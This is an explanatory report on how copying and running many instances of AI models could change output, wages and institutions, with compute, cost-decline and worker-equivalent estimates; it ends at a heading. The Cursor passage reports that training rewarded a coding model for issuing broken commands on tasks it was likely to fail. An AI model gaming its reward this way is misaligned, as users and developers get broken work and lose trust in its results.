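# How copying, parallel running and experience-sharing in AI systems could change social and economic outcomes

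## What can be copied, run in parallel and shared in an AI system

Most AI systems in wide use are language models, which are programs that take in and produce text. They can also write code, and can operate other software once someone connects them to it. Training a language model produces a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computers can copy it exactly, run many copies at once and, with more effort, give every copy the results of one copy's work. People can teach each other, but nobody can quickly duplicate a trained accountant. This report examines how this difference could affect output, wages, firms, politics and law, and how to reason about the effects when nobody can foresee all of them.

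### One model and its many copies

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a convenient example because it publishes both its systems and much of the engineering behind them. Its largest system of 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, is a *model*, meaning a trained AI system, and consists of 1.6 trillion numbers called *weights*. In the first stage of *training*, software repeatedly adjusted the weights so that the model got better at predicting the next *token* in a text. A token is the unit of text that a language model takes in or puts out, about three quarters of an English word. This stage used 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek then trained the model further on mathematics, coding and following instructions, and put the weights online for anyone to download. Most of the weights take up four bits each, so the whole file is close to a terabyte and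 fits on one disk.

*Inference* means running the finished model to get work from it. The chips calculate a probability for each possible next token, pick one at random according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. The weights don't change, but the text grows, and so does the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the chips from reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, with its own conversation or task but the same weights as the other copies.

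*Parallel running* means many copies of an AI system working at the same time. A thousand copies do not need a thousand sets of weights in memory, because the same chips can serve many conversations together. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports what happened when outside engineers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart of V4-Pro, on four AMD accelerators. A single conversation received about 89 tokens a second. With 64 conversations at once on the same accelerators, the total rose to 1,327 tokens a second, fifteen times as much, but each conversation's share fell to about 21.

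Commercial services do this on a far larger scale. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service for its earlier V3 and R1 models produced 168 billion tokens over 24 hours in early 2025, at an average speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second per reply. That would mean roughly 90,000 replies were in progress at once, on average.

*Compute*, the amount of calculation that chips can do, limits how many copies can run at once. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but running the copies takes chips and electricity that have other uses. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry".

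### Six advantages, and how far deployed systems have them

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages that digital systems have over biological ones, all of which grow with more compute. The report, written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, is about how AI might develop from human level to well beyond it. It covers future systems as well as present ones, so each advantage needs to be checked against the systems in use today.

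Deployed AI systems can already take in and produce text at high speed. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model running on twelve machines of eight chips each. Each machine took in 52,300 tokens a second, combined across many requests. At that rate, a machine takes in text equivalent to a 100,000-word book in under three seconds. Interaction with the physical world is also limited by the speed of sensors and actuators.

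**Processing speed.** Developers can speed up a single chain of calculation or run several side by side. Customers can already buy both, though the fastest options are scarce. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. The chipmaker Cerebras (2026), whose hardware runs the service, reports that the weights and numerical precision are the same as in the standard version. Speed tends to cost extra. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price at launch. Because speeds vary this much, the number of copies is hard to interpret without knowing how fast each one runs.

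**Working memory.** DeepSeek-V4 can hold a million tokens in context at once, about 750,000 words, which no person can do. Context is still limited, and systems do not always come with evidence that they work well near the limit. The engineers who ran the Flash version on AMD hardware set aside room for a million tokens but did not certify its speed or quality when all of that room was in use. Genewein and colleagues list near-unlimited context among the features that researchers are still trying to add.

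**Moving between computers.** Deployed systems can already do this in part. Anthropic serves the same Claude models on three families of chips, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. According to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing fault in August and September 2025 sent some requests for one model (16% in the worst hour) to servers set up for a different context length. Separately, a compiler bug on Google's chips could drop the most likely next token from consideration. Users of the same model therefore got normal or poor answers depending on which machine handled their request. Moving a model to new chips also takes labour. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis report thousands of engineering hours spent tuning DeepSeek-V4's performance. Genewein and colleagues describe the possibility of a system that changes computers in the middle of a run or runs across different kinds of hardware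 at once.

**Exact replication, including the memory state,** is routine for language models. DeepSeek saves key-value caches to disk, and when a new request begins with the same text as an old one, the service loads the saved state and continues from there. On the day described above, 342 billion of the service's 608 billion input tokens came from these saved states. The company's engineers can also pause a half-finished reply, store it and resume it later. For copies that operate software, *DeepSeek-V4* describes sealed-off practice computers, with hundreds of thousands running at once in a single cluster. Engineers can replay any past session from a log of every command.

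Identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour. Random token choice makes copies diverge, and so can rounding, because the order in which chips add up numbers may depend on which other requests they are handling. DeepSeek wrote special software to make the calculation identical to the last bit. Useful work may also depend on things that no file contains, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists local information, specialised tools and permissions. It also warns against assuming that a model instance reproduces an expert's judgment, experience or responsibilities.

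**High-bandwidth sharing of experience** is the item on the list furthest from present practice. *Experience-sharing* means making what one copy learned available to others, through written notes, pooled training data or the weights themselves. Genewein and colleagues include the most direct form, in which identical systems average the adjustments that each would make to its weights. Developers do this all the time during training, when thousands of chips work on different data and combine their results, but it mostly stops after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a leading model's weights are frozen once it is in service, and that telling it in a chat that it did well does not alter them. A company can store notes from one copy and show them to the next, but according to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, when a user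 corrects a deployed system, the lesson is rarely applied beyond that incident.

Cursor, a maker of programming tools, is one exception. It trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and releases new weights as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report modest gains in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They also report that engineers had been discarding cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so training rewarded it for issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Any change to shared weights, including a bad habit, reaches every copy that runs on them. Continual learning, in which the weights keep changing from the work a model does after release, would go further than these periodic updates, but it still needs an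 advance before it can be a general feature of leading models.

### What digital systems do worse

Genewein and colleagues also list some disadvantages of digital systems. Analog computation, in which physical quantities such as voltages directly represent values, could in principle use less energy. A digital system also has to convert signals each time it measures or moves something in the physical world. And speed does not help much when a task depends on slow physical processes. Digital researchers would still have to wait for experiments such as crop field trials, which take a season however many copies are running, and nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips at will.

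Their other candidate is how little information people take in and give out compared with what their brains process. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that this limit forces people to build compact models of the world and of each other. A system that can take in whole libraries is under less pressure to do so, and may form different or poorer abstractions. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing does seem to give models a working grasp of human concepts, but they leave open whether that is enough.

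### From property to institution

Suppose a company runs one million copies of an AI that can do a remote worker's job, meaning work that a person could do entirely through a computer and a network connection. This example assumes a number of copies in order to explore what would follow, without predicting when such a system might exist. Exploring this requires working out how the AI's digital properties affect the number of copies, how much work those copies get done, how that work affects the economy, and how the economic effects change institutions such as firms, courts and parliaments.

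The number of copies is the easiest part to estimate, since it depends mostly on things that engineers can measure. A million copies producing 20 tokens a second around the clock would produce about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, roughly ten times what DeepSeek's service produced on one day in 2025. The number can also change quickly, whereas training more human researchers takes years. Genewein and colleagues think that an operator could probably run about 20 times more instances of an artificial researcher within hours by taking compute away from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

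It is harder to establish how much work the copies do, and Sienicki and Sienicki call counting copies an inadequate measure of capability. The useful unit is the *worker-equivalent*, which is the number of copies, or of tokens per day, needed to do what one person does in a working day. A million copies would equal 100,000 workers if it takes ten to match one person because they need to check and redo each other's work, or three million workers if each copy runs through the night and does the work of three people. Both figures are hypothetical, but it is hard to rule out either until someone has measured the tasks in question. The copies may also make *correlated errors*, which are mistakes they make together because they share weights, data or instructions, and adding more copies does little to catch these.

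Economic outcomes also depend on what the copies cannot do. A *bottleneck* is an input or step that adding copies does not multiply, such as a signature, a laboratory or a customer's attention. Genewein and colleagues expect that cognitive tasks that still require people could become bottlenecks. Effects on institutions are even more uncertain because they depend on people's decisions, which may change in response to the forecasts themselves. Institutions and the economy can also affect how much copying happens. A law could cap the number of copies, and revenue from the copies could pay for more chips.

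Uncertainty grows quickly when an estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities. Suppose there are three, each known only to within a factor of three either way. If all the errors point in the same direction, the estimate can be off by a factor of 27. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the comparable margin is three to the power of √3, or about 6.7. Independence is a generous assumption, since someone who is too optimistic about chips may well be too optimistic about the other quantities. The calculation also leaves out uncertainty in steps that have no numbers attached.

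Sienicki and Sienicki, writing about how AI might cause human extinction, insist that each step in a causal chain needs its own empirical or theoretical argument, since evidence for one step does not support the whole chain. The rule applies equally to milder outcomes. For example, proof that a company can quickly start a million copies of an AI system does not show how those copies would affect wages.

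Some conclusions at the end of the chain are less fragile than others, though. A forecast of the average wage depends on every step being roughly right. The claim that courts will have to decide who is responsible for a copy's mistakes depends on much less, and it holds about as well for 100,000 worker-equivalents as for three million.

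## Choose the claim and argue for a lower bound

Writers on the effects of copyable AI make at least four kinds of claim, and often slide from one to another. Some kinds need much more evidence than others.

Once an AI can do a remote worker's job, a company with enough chips will be able to run a million copies. Anyone can check this with a calculation, without knowing what any company intends. A conditional claim is about what would follow from an assumption. For example, if it took ten copies to match one person, a million copies would add 100,000 workers to the supply of remote labour. A reader can agree with this even if they think no company will ever run a million copies. A forecast is about what is most likely, so it needs a probability for each step, including the steps that depend on what people decide. A lower bound, or floor, is a claim that an effect will be at least a certain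 size. Someone can make this claim without knowing the actual size.

An ambiguous sentence can be read as several different claims. "A million AI accountants could halve the price of an audit" might mean that the halving is feasible, that it would follow if regulators let software sign audits, that the speaker expects it, or that prices will fall by half or more. Evidence that the halving is feasible is fairly easy to get, but readers may conclude from it that prices are bound to fall.

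### How a lower-bound argument works

A *lower-bound argument* starts from assumptions weaker than the ones its author believes. The author assumes that AI ability is fixed at the human level, or at today's level, and that only one thing changes, such as being able to copy AI systems or run them more cheaply. The author then derives an effect and argues that it would be at least as large without these restrictions.

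Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) uses this form to answer people who think superintelligence is too strange to reason about. It asks readers to imagine a billion AIs that each match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. If someone could show that these AIs could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could too, and we wouldn't need a theory of how the smarter ones think to conclude that.

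To show that an effect in the actual world is at least a certain size, the argument must show that the effect would be at least that size under the restricted assumptions, and that the actual effect is at least as large as the effect under those assumptions. Authors usually spend their effort on the first step, which requires a model or a calculation, but problems tend to arise in the second.

That inequality is fairly safe for claims about what AIs could do, because a more capable system can do whatever a less capable one can. If the more capable system is too expensive to run, its owner can go back to the less capable one. The inequality is much less safe for claims about what will happen, because a government that would have tolerated a million ordinary AI clerks may ban a million brilliant ones. The actual effect would then be smaller than the one derived for ordinary clerks.

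The argument also works in only one direction, because a small effect in the restricted case doesn't rule out a large effect in the actual case. Epoch AI still sees some value in finding a small effect, because it shows people which further abilities they are disagreeing about.

### Exploratory engineering

The idea of setting a lower bound on what a future technology could do owes a lot to the engineer Eric Drexler, who is best known for proposing factories that would build products atom by atom. He called his method exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes one of his examples. In the early twentieth century, nobody had the skills or metalworking techniques to build a large space rocket. But physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure. Those who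 did the calculations were confident that a multistage rocket burning chemical fuel could reach orbit.

Drexler made the rules stricter in his technical book *Nanosystems*. Phoenix's *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* quotes the book's appendix on method, where Drexler rejects any device that would need materials stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. Stronger materials may well be found, but the design can't rely on them. The stated aim is to describe "lower bounds to the performance achievable" with devices that physics allows. Here, the lower bound would still hold without the restriction, because engineers wouldn't have to use a better material.

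One author's works can meet different standards of proof, and only the stricter ones support a lower bound. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler's *Engines of Creation* covered a wider range of possibilities less conservatively than his later book, and people sometimes took a criticism of one book as a criticism of the other.

Exploratory engineering has had some successes. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. It also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who worked out about 19 years early that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals to nearly the whole world. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples to make a point, and that the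 method might look much worse if anyone could see all the failed attempts.

The method is little help in predicting dates. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physics permits full nanotechnology and praises *Nanosystems* as a book with few likely errors, but he objects to Drexler's expectation that the technology will arrive suddenly and perhaps soon. Drexler's engineering results are equally consistent with technology improving at its present pace for another few centuries, or with progress slowing tenfold and taking millennia. Hanson guessed that the world had come 10 to 30% of the way in 27 years. "One shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance", he warns. Drexler was more careful in the 2015 conversation. He did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised research effort might manage it. Something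 can be possible and never happen, and treating a lower bound on what is possible as a lower bound on what will happen is probably the most common mistake in this kind of reasoning.

Engineers already copy AI systems every day, which makes copying an easier case than nanotechnology in one respect. The open questions are about what the copies could build or discover. Epoch AI proposes that researchers choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI, and then estimate how long the AI would take or what resources it would need. For example, they might assume that AIs can replace any remote worker and that each needs one Nvidia H100 chip to run. Epoch AI knows of only one public analysis of this type, by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double the system in weeks.

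### The Duplicator

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky assumes only that people can be copied, not that anyone becomes cleverer. The essay borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two. In Karnofsky's version, a copy starts with the original's mental state, or an earlier one, and then functions normally. People can make as many copies as they like, but each costs a noticeable amount.

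The machine would first relieve a shortage of particular people. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, can pursue only a few of the experiments that interest her. Her copies could pursue the rest, and some of them could go into physics or computer science.

Karnofsky expects a much larger effect from a feedback loop. In standard models of economic growth, output depends on labour, capital and productivity, and people raise productivity by having ideas. If extra output also leads to extra people, those people have more ideas, which raise output again, and growth accelerates. Karnofsky gives a toy economy in which 100 people each produce one unit a year and have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year, and every ten units of output are enough to make one more duplicate. As an illustration, suppose ideas keep coming at the same rate per person. Yearly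 output then rises from 100 units to about 840 after ten years and about 56,000 after sixteen. If the population stayed at 100, output after sixteen years would be only 218 units.

Those rates are invented, and the result depends on them. Ideas may get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Karnofsky acknowledges this and notes that technological progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. There is also a dispute about how well the accelerating model fits the last 5,000 years of economic history. And the loop must stop when it runs out of energy or atoms. Karnofsky thinks that before then the economy could double every year or even every month, compared with every few decades over the past century.

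The argument therefore supports the claim that growth would accelerate if people could copy themselves, spent much of their output on copying, and did not exhaust the supply of ideas too fast. It doesn't support a forecast, because no machine like the Duplicator exists. To apply the argument to a real technology, one has to show that the technology does at least what the Duplicator does.

Karnofsky's next essay in the series tries to do this for *brain emulations*, or "digital people", which are hypothetical computer simulations of particular people's brains that behave as those people would. He draws on Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes in detail a world full of them. A digital person could run faster than a human brain or be paused. That person or an owner could also make hundreds of temporary copies, each trying a different approach to a problem, and then copy the most successful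 one. Social scientists could test the effects of meditation by comparing a digital person who meditates with a copy who doesn't. Karnofsky therefore expects digital people to have a bigger effect than the Duplicator would.

He adds that similar consequences would follow from any technology that could both duplicate human minds and allow extreme control over their experiences and surroundings. Duplication is enough for the growth argument if the copies can do the necessary work, but other effects he describes, such as virtual worlds free of pain and societies designed never to change, require control. Writers who cite the essay as saying that duplication alone would have all these effects leave out half of his condition.

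The Duplicator copies whole people, including their hands, but software has no body. Moving from duplicated people to digital ones therefore adds speed but removes the ability to do physical work directly, so the inequality E(a) ≥ E(r) no longer follows automatically. Karnofsky replies that digital people could still do everything needed to make more computers, and thereby more digital people, which would mean cheaper raw materials, chip design, manufacturing and energy. That may be true, but it is a claim about mines, factories and robots, and needs separate evidence. Present AI systems also fall short because a duplicated person keeps learning from work and a deployed language model mostly doesn't. The Duplicator therefore gives a lower bound only for AI that can match people at the tasks that keep the loop going.

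Even a well-supported lower bound on the size of an effect leaves open whether the effect is good. Karnofsky makes this point about the Duplicator, which might end material need or might start a race between people who make as many copies of themselves as possible to take over the population. Drexler was less cautious about nanotechnology, arguing that abundance would leave people with little reason to fight over resources. Hanson, on Overcoming Bias, calls this wishful thinking, since most economists long ago gave up the idea that people stop wanting more once they have "enough".

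### Cognitive Industrialization

Genewein and colleagues start their lower-bound argument closer to the present, holding AI ability at today's level and assuming only that it gets cheaper to run. Each year, chips give about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given task to about a third. Together, these gains multiply the amount of AI work a dollar buys by about 4.5 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. They leave out the growth in spending on chips, about 2.5 times a year, because a sceptic may doubt that it can last.

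A workload that costs C today would then cost C/4ᵗ after t years. A $1 billion workload would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten. A $1 million workload would cost about a dollar after ten years. The kinds of work Genewein and colleagues have in mind include moving the 500,000-line code of the software tool Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. They expect this sort of work to become a commodity that many interchangeable suppliers sell cheaply, which would happen even if the best AI systems never improved again. They call the result *Cognitive Industrialization*, by analogy with what machines did to physical work.

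The hardware figure of 1.5 holds up reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* found that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. But this is an average, and some years will be well below it. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Raw performance may also understate progress on the most relevant work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

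The software figure is less secure. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025. To get closer to actual costs, it looked separately at models with public weights, which leave little room for a markup because any company can run them. Among those that offered the best score for the money when they came out, the price of reaching a given score on a test of difficult science questions fell 3.2-fold a year after dividing out hardware improvements, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. With hardware included, it fell 4.6-fold a year, with an interval from 2.2 to 9.6.

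Four is thus a little below the middle of the range and almost twice the low end. Genewein and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and it is compared with some published figures. Gundlach and colleagues found that market prices for the most cost-effective models fell five- to tenfold a year overall. Epoch AI found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance, but warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist. Prices can also fall because sellers accept thinner margins, which can't go on for ten years. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Given this disagreement, a figure near the middle of one study's interval is a best guess rather than a lower bound, which should start from the low end.

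The benchmarks may be a poor guide to remote work, too. The closest one in the price study asks models to fix real software problems. Gundlach and colleagues had only 13 data points for the most cost-effective models on that test, and their interval is wide enough to include rising prices. They also found that the price of the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. If that pattern holds, the price of today's frontier abilities may fall more slowly in a few years, when those abilities will look modest.

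A separate problem arises from combining the assumptions. Leaving out growth in spending looks cautious, and so does keeping software progress at a long-established rate. But developers pay for software progress partly by spending on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with a standard equation from growth economics,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ,

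where A is the quality of the algorithms, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much additional compute helps and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of algorithmic quality. The effect can be large. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they estimate that AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2033. If past trends in compute simply continued, it would do so by 2029.

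Suppose that software gains of 3 times a year depend on compute growing 3.75 times a year, 1.5 times from better hardware and 2.5 times from higher spending. If spending stops growing, compute grows only 1.5 times a year, which is about 31% of the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Software gains then slow to about 1.4 times a year, and hardware and software together cut costs 2.1-fold a year instead of 4-fold. This calculation is rough. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that compute is the only input to research, leaving out researchers, and their equation concerns the cost of training models, which may behave differently from the cost of running them. But it shows that a forecast can be too optimistic even when each number in it looks cautious.

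The table gives illustrative costs for the same $1 billion workload under different assumptions. Each row assumes a constant rate for the whole period.

| Yearly fall in running cost | After six years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold: the headline assumption | $244,000 | $954 |
| 2.2-fold: low end of the price study's interval | $8.8 million | $380,000 |
| 2.1-fold: software slows when spending stops growing | $11.7 million | $600,000 |
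| 1.7-fold: the rate for the weakest models | $41 million | $5 million |

The ten-year figures differ by a factor of more than 5,000, so "under $1,000" is not a conservative estimate. But even in the slowest row, the cost falls 200-fold in a decade. Genewein and colleagues say that some degree of Cognitive Industrialization is highly plausible even if their estimates are off by several orders of magnitude. This weaker claim is much easier to defend than the dollar amounts.

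Another premise is that frontier ability can stall while efficiency keeps improving. This could happen if, for instance, better models became too expensive to train. But if ability stalls because researchers run out of good ideas, they may also run out of ideas for saving compute. In Tadepalli's model of AI research, a single level of technology determines both how many tasks AI can do and how efficiently it does them, so if one stopped improving, the other generally would too.

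There is better evidence that the cheap work would become a commodity. Gundlach and colleagues compared models by price and performance and found that those with public weights dominated the low- and mid-priced range, while the top of the range was still mostly proprietary. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to a model with public weights.

### How far cheap copies go

Being able to run many copies of an AI cheaply is worth less if the remaining work needs a more capable AI. Tadepalli points out that the usual growth models treat researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and has the same doubt about copies of a weak AI.

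His alternative divides research into tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people must do the rest. If running AI became free and the number of copies unlimited, research output would still be at most

L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where L is what the human researchers would produce alone and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses for σ, an AI that could do half of the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold, even with people concentrating on the other half. That is a large effect, but it has a ceiling, and pushing the price of the AI down from $1,000 to $1 would barely change it.

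Genewein and colleagues give two other reasons why cheaper running might matter less than the arithmetic suggests. Companies might use most of the additional compute for AI research or simulations, leaving little for serving customers. And much useful work may require the newest models, especially where people compete. An old model that finds software flaws for a dollar is little use to a defender whose attacker has a better one. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, as models grew and used more reasoning to answer each question.

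### When law or refusal undoes the floor

People may also decline to use a technology that is cheap and works well. Genewein and colleagues leave legal and regulatory constraints out of their scope, so their lower bound concerns what the work would cost, not how much of it people would buy. A professional body could require people to sign every audit, patients could refuse to talk to an AI, or a company could take twenty years to reorganise. A complete and well-enforced ban could reduce the work done by copies to zero.

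On the account of history Karnofsky favours, more output led to more people for thousands of years, and growth accelerated. The loop broke in the demographic transition, when richer families chose to have fewer children even though no one had outlawed large families. An economist in 1750 who treated the old pattern as a floor on future population growth would have been badly wrong. The Duplicator would make it quick to produce more people, but someone would still have to want them. Owners of AI copies would likewise decide whether to spend their revenue on more copies or on something else.

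A ban on copies doesn't change what they could do, so it doesn't refute claims about what is possible. It also doesn't refute conditional claims that already assume the ban. Suppose the law allows only 100,000 of a million copies to run, and it takes ten copies to match one person. The copies would still do the work of 10,000 people, and the claim would fail only if the cap were tighter or the copies worse than assumed. Slow adoption is a problem mainly for lower bounds that specify a date. If companies take twenty years to reorganise, a claim about the next five years may fail even if the same claim about the next fifty holds.

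A lower bound on the temptation to use copies also holds. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a workload that costs $1 billion now would cost $5 million in ten years. A country could keep refusing to run the workload, but it would be giving up more and more, and if other countries did not refuse, it might need inspectors or chip controls to stop its own companies from running it. So someone who can't say whether copies will do most remote work may still be able to say that governments will face pressure either to allow their use or to police it.

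Claims differ in how many people would have to refuse to use copies to make them false. A country's own laws could keep copies out of its accountancy firms, so that its accountants' wages fall by less than the claimed lower bound. A claim that someone, somewhere, will use many copies to look for flaws in other people's software is much harder to make false, because it needs only one willing user with enough chips. DeepSeek's weights are already on the internet, and no government can recall every file that people have downloaded.

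## Count how many copies could run

The number of people whose work a given set of chips could do, by running copies of an AI, is

N = C / (f × h),

where N is the number of worker-equivalents, C is the compute available for inference each day, f is the compute that one token takes, and h is the number of tokens it takes to do one person's working day. C divided by f is the number of tokens the chips can produce in a day. Someone who already knows that number from usage figures can simply divide it by h.

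The amount of human work that copies can do depends on how many tokens a person's working day takes, as well as on the number of copies. A copy that produces 20 tokens a second around the clock produces about 1.7 million a day. If a working day takes 240,000 tokens, that copy does the work of about seven people. If it takes 8 million, matching one person requires nearly five copies. Both figures for a working day come from the same published estimate.

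### OpenAI's capacity in 2025

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried to work out N for OpenAI, counting only tasks that AI could already do. They estimated the company's daily tokens in two ways.

One way to estimate how many copies could run is to start from the number of chips. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, with about 44% of them, or 480,000, running models for users. Chips run well below their rated speed on this kind of work, so Epoch AI assumed they reached 5 to 30% of it, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably took 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which implies roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

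The other approach starts from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding 25% for businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate, combining the two approaches, was 19 trillion.

The value of h is harder to estimate. People think more than they speak or write, so Epoch AI used an estimate of the speed of thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours this comes to roughly 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would match the work of 80 million people. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought, so Epoch AI also looked at tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On these software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens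 for work that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could match the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.

Epoch AI's combined median estimate is that OpenAI's chips equal 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Much of that spread reflects real differences between tasks, so the chips equal a different number of workers for each kind of work. GPT-5 can translate a document with far fewer tokens than a person would think for the same job, but it may use a million tokens to find a bug that a programmer finds in an hour.

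Even the low end is large for some purposes. Epoch AI guesses that the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, not all of whom do research.

### Counting brains instead of tokens

An older method divides the available compute by the compute needed to match a human brain. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. At that rate, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is about 70 times larger.

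The gap is still large, and it comes from the formula's denominator. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day. On Epoch AI's median figures, GPT-5 took around 5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a working day of 8 million tokens took about 4 × 10¹⁸. Even at the high end of the software measurements, GPT-5 did a day's work with about a twentieth of the compute in the brain-based estimate.

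The brain method would be expected to give a lower count than the token method, because it allows for everything a brain does, including seeing, balancing, managing digestion and running during sleep. The token method allows only for producing the work. The brain figure is also a guess about biology. If 10¹⁴ operations a second were enough, the count would rise tenfold. Using brains made sense when there was no AI system to measure, but measured tokens are better evidence for tasks that AI systems can now do. Nobody can measure h for tasks they can't do yet, so the brain method remains a rough guide to what an AI might need for those.

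### Earlier counts

Before 2025, most counts started from the computing power used for training, because a developer that has just trained a model has many chips it can use to run it. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each on the computing power used to create it.

In 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run 300,000 copies of it. He assumed that training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10¹⁸ a second. At 10¹² operations per token, the same chips could produce 3 million tokens a second, which he divided by about 10 tokens a second for each copy. He expected the number of copies to grow about tenfold with each new generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

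By the same measure, Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens a day would equal about 22 million copies of GPT-5, seven times Davidson's figure. Davidson had assumed that a GPT-5 token would take ten times as much compute as a GPT-4 token, but Epoch AI's estimate of compute per token for GPT-5 is lower than even his estimate for GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came closer on this point in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he assumed that the cost per token would stay roughly flat. He expected that perhaps 100 million human-equivalents could run once AI could do any professional's work, and that they would soon work at ten or more times human speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) of millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size he expected by about 2027.

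The amount of computation needed per token matters even more over longer periods. Suppose that a developer in 2030 trains a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days, then uses the same chips to run it, and that 10 tokens a second equal one person's work. If each token takes as much computation as Davidson assumed for GPT-4, the chips could match 2.3 billion people. If the computation per token rises with the square root of training compute, as roughly happens when developers enlarge the model and its training data together, they could match 28 million. If it rises in direct proportion to training compute, they could match about 350,000, whatever the size of the training run.

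Two other methods give estimates near the middle of the range. Dividing the same compute by 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain gives 23 million copies. Counting hardware gives 26 million, if a company has 102 million H100-equivalents and each produces 2.6 tokens a second from a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4. Their agreement is weak evidence, since each depends on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, every token-based count falls tenfold.

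### The world's capacity

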